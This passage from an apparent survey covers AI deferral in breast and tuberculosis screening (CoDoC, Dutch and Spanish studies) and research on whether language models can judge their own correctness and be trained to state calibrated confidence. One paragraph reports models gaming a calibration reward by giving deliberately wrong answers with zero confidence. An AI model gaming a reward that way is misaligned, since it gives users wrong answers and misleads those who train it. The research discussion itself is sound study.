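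The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. Doctors confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the result. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom a screening method recalls for further tests, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A false positive here is a woman without cancer who is recalled, not a good answer that the assessor blocks.

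| Method | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, at the same rate of missed cancers. The rounded figures in the table give a slightly smaller reduction of a fifth, from about 990 healthy women recalled to about 790. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, which is the reported 66% reduction in workload. The AI alone produced more false positives and missed more cancers than double reading, yet combining the two gave better results than either, so the AI and the clinicians must have made some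 of their mistakes on different women.

Some of the study's other comparisons present CoDoC more favorably. The study counts a result as "non-inferior" if it is less than five percentage points worse, a margin that for sensitivity equals about 21 of the 414 cancers. It also describes deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. But sensitivity at that setting was 64.4%, against 67.6% for double reading, so about 13 more women with cancer would have been cleared.

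The team also tested an AI from different developers on mammograms from New York. Specificity rose from the clinicians' 84.5% to 90.9% with sensitivity unchanged at 96.7%, and the number of human readings fell by about half. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figure is imprecise.

For tuberculosis, the task was to decide from a chest X-ray who should have a genetic test of their sputum. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and included the scores of five commercial AI systems. All five were better than the radiologists on average. For three of them, CoDoC still reduced false positives by 5–15% without a significant loss of sensitivity. The largest gain was for the third manufacturer's system, whose specificity rose from 62.7% to 67.7%. For the other two, specificity rose but sensitivity fell, and CoDoC was no better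 than the AI alone.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two systems. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even so, it hardly improved on the AI. No assessor that relies on these scores alone could have done much better. An assessor with access to the X-rays might have, if the images showed which cases the radiologists read better than the AI.

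### Dutch and Spanish screening without a separate assessor

In a Dutch study from 2025, the AI's own uncertainty determines who reads a mammogram. The AI marks suspicious regions in the image, estimates how likely each is to be malignant, and then produces a result for the whole examination. The study measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average estimate for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no probability, entropy is highest at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

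The assessor is therefore a calculation on the reading model's own output, with a threshold that the researchers chose using other data. It uses no second model and does not estimate how well a radiologist would do on the case. In a precursor study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) obtained such averages by running the same network several times with randomly varied layers. This resembles averaging the outputs of an ensemble whose members all come from one set of weights.

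The 2025 study used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to evaluate the method. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI's assessments were classed as certain for 38% of the examinations. The AI would have handled these alone, and two radiologists would have read the rest. This system would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every examination.

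The AI's performance depended on which examinations it read. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025) reports that the AI's sensitivity was only 61.6% when it had to read all of them at the specificity of double reading. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, although cancer was about equally common in both groups. The uncertainty measure therefore did more than pick out women at low risk. However, the AI would have cleared one 52-year-old woman with certainty, even though the radiologists had recalled her and doctors then found an early form of cancer. The first of her two radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious.

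AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions. RSNA quotes lead researcher Sarah Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. A radiologist could review the AI's recalls with little extra work because there are few of them, but checking the mammograms of the women the AI clears would take far more.

The Spanish study, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, was prospective, meaning it followed new patients rather than analyzing old records. It included 31,301 women who had routine screening between 2022 and 2024. A commercial AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Bahl, 2026, *Breast Imaging in Focus*). The roughly 70% of examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's review. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

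One score thus determines both the diagnosis and whether to defer, so the actor and the assessor are the same component. The system can clear a woman on its own but cannot recall her, whereas the Dutch system can do both.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a 63.6% reduction in workload. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Since no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations, the additional cancers must come from the other 30%, where the AI helped the radiologists. The higher detection rate is therefore evidence for AI support during reading, but it does not show that leaving the low-risk examinations unread improves detection.

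These workload figures are a poor way to rank the systems because, as the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out, operators determine the saving when they choose the threshold. Operators can also keep a person involved in every case. In a Swedish randomised trial with over 100,000 women, described in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist instead of two. A woman whose risk is scored too low misses the second reading, but a radiologist still reads her mammogram.

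### From past records to real deferral

CoDoC's results and the Dutch results come from simulations. When the simulated system deferred a case, researchers used the decision clinicians had made years earlier in routine practice. In a real system, clinicians would no longer see most of the easy cases, and might know that the remaining ones were difficult for the AI. This could make them more careful or more tired. Dvijotham and colleagues assume that clinicians and the AI judge each case independently, and they call for prospective studies of how clinicians would respond.

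Clinicians appear to treat a case differently when an AI has flagged it. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial with 54,991 women in which radiologists jointly discussed suspicious examinations before recalling anyone. They recalled 14.2% of the cases flagged by radiologists but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by radiologists. The radiologists apparently applied a stricter standard to the AI's warnings during their discussions. The trial concerned warnings rather than deferrals, but it shows that a radiologist's record on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to their decisions on cases from an AI.

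Clinicians' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If an AI had a 78% chance of correctly clearing a healthy woman, deferring to the radiologist could be the better choice in the early morning but not in the late morning. Their remedy gives the assessor a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. It worked better than ordinary learning to defer in their experiments, but the experts were simulated. In screening, it may take years to learn whether a cleared woman had cancer, which is too late to help the assessor detect a radiologist's fatigue that morning.

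CoDoC can become less reliable when the images change, even if the clinicians stay the same. It learns which of the AI's scores are trustworthy, but a new scanner or a software update may shift those scores. If an update raised every score by 0.1, CoDoC could leave some images to the AI that it would previously have sent to clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues say that such equipment changes need further study.

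The CoDoC team tested a change of population by applying the AI developed on their earlier British and American data to mammograms from another American screening centre. The AI was noticeably less accurate there. After the team retrained only CoDoC on local cases, the combined system had a specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the local clinicians, with 55% fewer human readings. In a further test, 40 local cases were enough to improve on both the AI and the clinicians. A practical advantage of a small, separate assessor is that a hospital can adapt it without changing the diagnostic model. But CoDoC cannot detect a new scanner or population from a score, so somebody has to notice the change and collect cases with known outcomes.

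Some differences between patients show up in the scores. The diagnostic AI had much lower specificity than the readers for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women even though it did not receive their ages. These deferrals recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combined system still did not outperform the readers in this group.

When an AI handles more examinations alone, a hospital collects fewer new clinical opinions for checking or retraining the assessor. In the Radiology Business article *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme leaves a large share of mammograms unread by radiologists.

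## Predicting a language model's errors from inside and from outside

CoDoC works from a single score, but a language model computes far more than appears in its output. The best argument for letting such a model judge its own answers is that some of this hidden information may concern its reliability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, calls this idea *privileged access*. The hypothesis is that a model with suitable prompting or training can use internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour.

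Suppose a model is asked when a small football club was founded and answers "1911". It may have retrieved the year from something it learned well or filled in a plausible number. The computation may differ between these cases even though the text is the same. If only the model itself can use that difference, a separate assessor is at a disadvantage. If other components can use it too, or if it hardly exists, designers can choose the assessor on other grounds.

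### Four ways to read confidence

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of the letter B can serve as the confidence score for option B, much like an image classifier's softmax response. Free text is harder because probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". One solution is to show the model the question with a finished answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of "true", a measure known as P(True).

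A *stated number* is a confidence figure that the model writes out, such as on a scale from 0 to 100. Users can request one even when a company does not disclose token probabilities, but the model generates the figure as it does any other text. *Agreement among samples* is how often the model gives the same answer when the user asks the original question several times, with some randomness in the replies. This method does not require asking the model about its confidence.

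The fourth method is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes in each layer while processing text. To train a probe, researchers record the activations for many questions, note whether the model answered each one correctly, and fit the probe to predict correctness from the activations.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three of these signals on the same 99 trivia questions. They had no access to token probabilities, so their P(True) is a figure that the model gave in a second call. The table shows the AUROC of each signal:

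| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little. Agreement between samples may be a weak signal because a model that has learned something false will often repeat it when asked again. In four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Stated confidence also varied with the wording of the question. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question but kept the answers the same, the stated confidence crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

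Older and smaller models were often much worse at stating their confidence as a number. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain et al., 2025) tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Classifiers that used the models' internal signals predicted whether answers were correct with about 75% accuracy, while the stated numbers often barely beat always predicting the more common outcome. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.512 for the number stated after answering and 0.847 for the best internal classifier. For the newer Llama 3 8B, however, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.783 and 0.790.

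When a probe is more accurate than a model's replies, the token probabilities may still contain the information the replies lack. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half did not follow. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". This gap was smaller for invalid conclusions but always favoured "yes", and shifting the cut-off by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the raw scores.

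Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote free-form answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. But in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier with 202 surface features reached an AUROC of only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second answer would be right.

### "I know" or "this is easy"

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that introduced P(True). Its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On open questions, answers that the model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments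 further, especially for short answers. Models of every size were worse at judging a large model's answers than a small model's, and they tended to overestimate the plausibility of their own answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict success before answering. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question, added a small output head to the model, and trained the head and the model together to predict the share of correct answers. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but fell to 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories, which the training had not covered. P(IK) did respond to new information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question.

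But a high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different texts. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's score was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

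They then trained models A and B to predict each other's success as well as their own. Both predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. So there was some sign that B had private information about its own success, but no sign that A did.

### When another model is the better judge

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated this exchange with much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) to predict its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects. The predictor saw the question and the full response in one version, and only the question in the other.

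| Predictor and target | Accuracy with the response | AUROC with the response | Accuracy without it | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Llama | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

When the response was visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness clearly better than Llama did. This doesn't require any insight into Llama. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong because it has learned the right one.

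Removing the response controls for this advantage, because a predictor that sees only the question has no answer to check and has to estimate whether the target model will succeed. If Llama had private information about its own success, it should now beat Qwen at predicting Llama, but it did not. The accuracy figures are weak evidence, because a rule that always predicts success would do about equally well. Llama also had no advantage in AUROC, which is more informative. Qwen did lead by 0.031 when predicting itself, but this could reflect either private information or Qwen being a better predictor.

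Fine-tuning might have hidden a natural ability for self-assessment, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without further training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It judged Gemma3-4B's answers with an AUROC of 0.822, while Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 on its own answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest score, 0.794, was on its own answers.

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, one assessor can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a *general correctness model* from Qwen3-8B. They collected responses to MMLU questions from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and had another model, which was given the right answers, mark each response as right or wrong. Every training example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its full response and the verdict. They trained Qwen3-8B to output "yes" for right responses and "no" for wrong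 ones, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. They used about 70% of the questions for training and a separate quarter, about 3,500 per model, for testing.

| Target | Assessor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama's own P(True) | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | General model | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on its own record | 81.4% | 0.035 | 0.835 |
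| Qwen3-8B | General model | 83.4% | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | Qwen3-8B trained on Phi's record | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3-mini | General model, no Phi data | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 |

The comparison with Llama's own P(True) is uneven, because the general model was trained for the task and Llama was not. The Qwen3-8B rows are a better test, since both assessors start from the same weights. In those rows, the general model, trained on the records of eight models, did better than a specialist trained on the record of one, even at predicting that one model's errors. The general model was trained on about eight times as many examples as a specialist, although eight specialists together used as many as it did. The Phi-3-mini rows show that the skill carries over to a model absent from the training data.

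Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the general model's input to find out what it relied on. Accuracy fell when they replaced the full response with just the answer letter, so the wording of a response contains useful clues. It fell again when they removed the letter. In the version with only the letter, leaving out the answering model's name also lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The general model therefore combines what it has learned about the subject with clues in the wording and each model's record.

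When the general model moved from MMLU to trivia questions, it still ranked answers as well as a specialist trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with the specialist's 0.023. As with CoDoC, a little local data was enough to adapt the assessor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### Asking twenty models whether they can answer

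Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' self-reports show private self-knowledge. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's ability to judge, without attempting a task, whether it in particular can do it, rather than whether the task is hard for language models in general. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks and asked each model to judge, yes or no, whether it could answer.

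In one test, the researchers picked a typical model for each benchmark, or two models for SQuAD, a set of factual questions. They asked each chosen model for its judgement 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single judgements. The average predicted the chosen model's success better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for Haiku's own confidence. The exception was GPT-4o on a general knowledge test, where the AUROC was 0.630 for the average and 0.632 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

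A model could still have private information about itself despite this result. Averaging over many models cancels out much of their individual noise, so the average could do better even if each model had some useful insight into itself. Moran and Whiting tested this more directly by comparing pairs of models. If models have private information, then when one predicts it can answer a question and another predicts it cannot, the more confident one should be right more often. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.037, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even this disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

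One set of mathematics problems was an apparent exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, and was not significant when both were of the same type. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and many of them had solved the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge. A judgement made by solving the problem can still be useful to a designer, but it takes about as much computation as answering, and another model could attempt the same problem.

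The yes-or-no replies also failed to reflect useful information in the questions and the written reasoning. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own judgements had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. A simple classifier reached 0.788 using features of the question and of Gemini's written reasoning, such as how often words like "maybe" and "wait" occurred.

### Questions on which the models differ

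Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons over all questions can hide private knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose Llama and Qwen agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions. A probe that reads Llama's activations and predicts Llama's success perfectly will also be right about Qwen 80% of the time, even though it has no information about Qwen. It will be wrong about Qwen on all of the other 200 questions, which are the *disagreement subset*.

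The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each served in turn as the target. With Qwen as the target, it went as follows:

1. Qwen answers every question, and the researchers mark the answers as right or wrong.
2. All the models process the same questions. The researchers record the activations at the last token of the question, before any answer, in every fifth layer.
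3. They train a *self-probe* on Qwen's activations and *external probes* on those of the other models. All the probes learn to predict whether Qwen is right.
4. They compare the self-probe's AUROC, averaged over layers, with that of the best external probe.
5. They repeat the comparison on the test questions where Qwen and the other model differ in correctness, without retraining the probes.

Retraining only on questions from the disagreement subset would spoil the last step, because a probe on Llama's activations could learn to predict Llama's success and reverse the result.

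On all the questions together, the self-probes had no consistent advantage, which fits Xiao and colleagues' results. On the disagreement subset, they did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

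The differences in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models. The largest difference, for Gemma on trivia questions, was 6.8% of the distance from the best external probe's AUROC to a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for that probe and 0.53 for the self-probe, both close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

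The subset also puts external probes at a disadvantage. A probe on Llama's activations may have learned to rely on signs of Llama's success, which mislead it about Qwen whenever only one of the two models is right. The result is still evidence of private information, because this hurts the external probe more only if those signs are clearer in Llama's activations than in Qwen's, which would itself be private information. But the gap is a poor estimate of what a designer would gain, because nobody can select the subset without knowing the right answers, and over all questions the gain was small or absent.

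In mathematics, the self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreement subset. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a maths problem depends on the problem's structure, which any model can process, while success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has memorised. On factual questions, the self-probes' advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This pattern supports their explanation, because it is what one would expect if the signal came from retrieving a fact.

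The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Qwen-3-32B showed the same advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third. The study did not cover programming or common-sense reasoning, and its probes may have missed signals that a more powerful classifier would find. The probes also read only the question, so the results do not show whether private information helps in judging a finished answer.

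Research on other kinds of self-prediction is also divided. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes experiments by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted their own and each other's responses to changed prompts. Each model's responses were predicted as well by the other model as by itself. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

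### A separate probe can use inside information

Even where private information exists, that alone does not mean the actor should be its own assessor. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, the "self-probe" reads the target model's own activations, but it is a separate classifier with its own weights and training objective. The target model is not trained to make the classifier more accurate or to get favourable judgements from it. ConfidNet has a similar arrangement in image classification. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the whole model for P(IK), so the actor changed along with the assessor.

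A probe therefore lets designers separate answering from confidence assessment in weights, training reward and authority to withhold an answer, while still using information from inside the model. It requires access to the model's activations, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually don't. Customers can still use an assessor that reads text, like Xiao and colleagues' general model. A company could combine the two, since the probe uses activations and the text-based assessor uses wording and past performance. Neither study tested this.

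However, access to the activations does not guarantee an independent judgement. Lu (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that a model's answers are usually right when the model judges them to be right. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may therefore learn to detect the model's judgement instead of the truth. To distinguish these cases, Lu collected wrong answers that a model endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and right answers that it rejected. A probe that detects truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

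Lu trained simple probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about films, and the other way round, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight comparisons, the probes' ranking followed the model's judgement, even though the probes were trained only on correctness labels. Lu deliberately selected cases where the two conflicted, so the experiment does not show how common such cases are. But they include the errors that an actor would not catch by checking itself, and the probes would tend to miss them too. A second model could catch these errors if it has learned the right answer.

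## Training a model's stated confidence under a reward of its own

A probe estimates a model's reliability from its activations without changing the model. Developers can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately. The actor and the assessor then share all their weights and information, and only their training rewards can differ. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards need to differ, because some find that a single reward for both accuracy and honest confidence makes the answers worse.

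### How rewarding correctness affects confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each response with its group:

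$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and a wrong answer gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 10%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the reward drives a model towards certainty. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model can maximise it by always writing the same correct response. But it would score equally well if it varied between several correct responses, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring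 it.

The algorithm may also contribute. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models with the same kind of reward. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training on mathematics problems. They also measured *positive calibration error* (PCE), which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. When they calculated confidence from token probabilities, the average PCE over five test sets rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

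Other measures improved, however. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. (PCE as defined cannot exceed ECE, so the reported PCE is probably an average over the overconfident groups alone.) When the model stated its confidence as a number, PCE fell too, from 0.426 to 0.363. But the stated numbers became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports this decline under GRPO as accuracy improves.

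An overconfident model's ECE can fall just because its accuracy rises. This does not lower the ECE on subjects where accuracy stays the same. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### RLCR: one reward for accuracy and honesty

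The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.81, and lower scores are better. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, subtracts this score from the reward for correctness:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{right}]-\bigl(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\bigr)^2$$

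The model writes its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its stated confidence, *q*. Suppose its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.9, its reward is 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.27. If it states 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36, the highest for any *q*.

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. The model therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives this answer and states its true chance of being right.

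Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the same problem arises if the Brier score counts too heavily. If it counted double, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12 even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. They prove that this incentive is absent when the Brier score has a weight of up to one, the weight RLCR uses. On real datasets, they observe such gaming with rewards that allow it.

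RLCR's reward is also closely related to the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use for abstention. Suppose someone draws the threshold τ at random between 0 and 1 and releases the answer only if *q* exceeds it. Under Terven and colleagues' rule, a right answer has an expected score of $q-q^2/2$ and a wrong one $-q^2/2$. Both are half of the corresponding RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a confidence figure for users with many different thresholds rather than for a single threshold, as the abstention rule does.

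Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and compared it with ordinary RLVR. They also trained a second model of the same size to judge the RLVR model's answers:

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
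| Six other datasets | RLVR with second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLVR with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The models in the first six rows were trained on HotpotQA, and those in the last three on mathematics. RLCR lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the subjects it was trained on. Its confidence was also more reliable than the second model's on the six unfamiliar datasets. The second model was clearly better at ranking answers in mathematics, but using it meant training and running another large model.

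Asking the model to think about its uncertainty does not explain most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary RLVR model for the same written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Developers can extend this kind of training to longer work, for example by rewarding a proof generator for honest self-analysis.

### The gradient-conflict result

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with RLCR and offered a mathematical explanation based on the gradients of two objectives. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest.

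For one question, let $R(y)$ be 1 if response *y* is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to that response. The accuracy objective $J_{\text{acc}}$ is the average of $R$ over the model's possible responses, and $\text{Conf}$ is the average of $\phi$. The calibration objective is $J_{\text{cal}}=-\ell(\text{Conf},J_{\text{acc}})$, where $\ell$ is a loss for the mismatch between the two averages. The result needs two main assumptions:

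- The model is overconfident on this question, so $\text{Conf}>J_{\text{acc}}$, and the loss increases if confidence rises further.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so $\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi)>0$.

Then

$$\left\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\right\rangle_{F^{-1}}=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi)<0.$$

Here *c* is the average confidence. The left side compares the two directions, using the Fisher information matrix *F* to account for how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's responses. A negative value means the directions are more than a right angle apart. Making correct responses more likely raises average confidence, because these responses have higher confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower its average confidence.

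The result applies only to overconfident models. With a squared-error loss, the same formula gives zero for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. For an underconfident model it gives a positive value, so the two objectives support each other. Even for an overconfident model, some small step improves both objectives unless the directions that improve them are exactly opposite. The result is also consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible end point of training rather than how training gets there.

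A more serious limitation is that the derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, although training changes it. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.50. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91, which the derivation treats as a move away from the target of 0.50. But the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31.

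If the target moves with the model and the loss is the squared error, the right side of the formula becomes

$$2\,(\text{Conf}-J_{\text{acc}})\,\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(R)-\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr).$$

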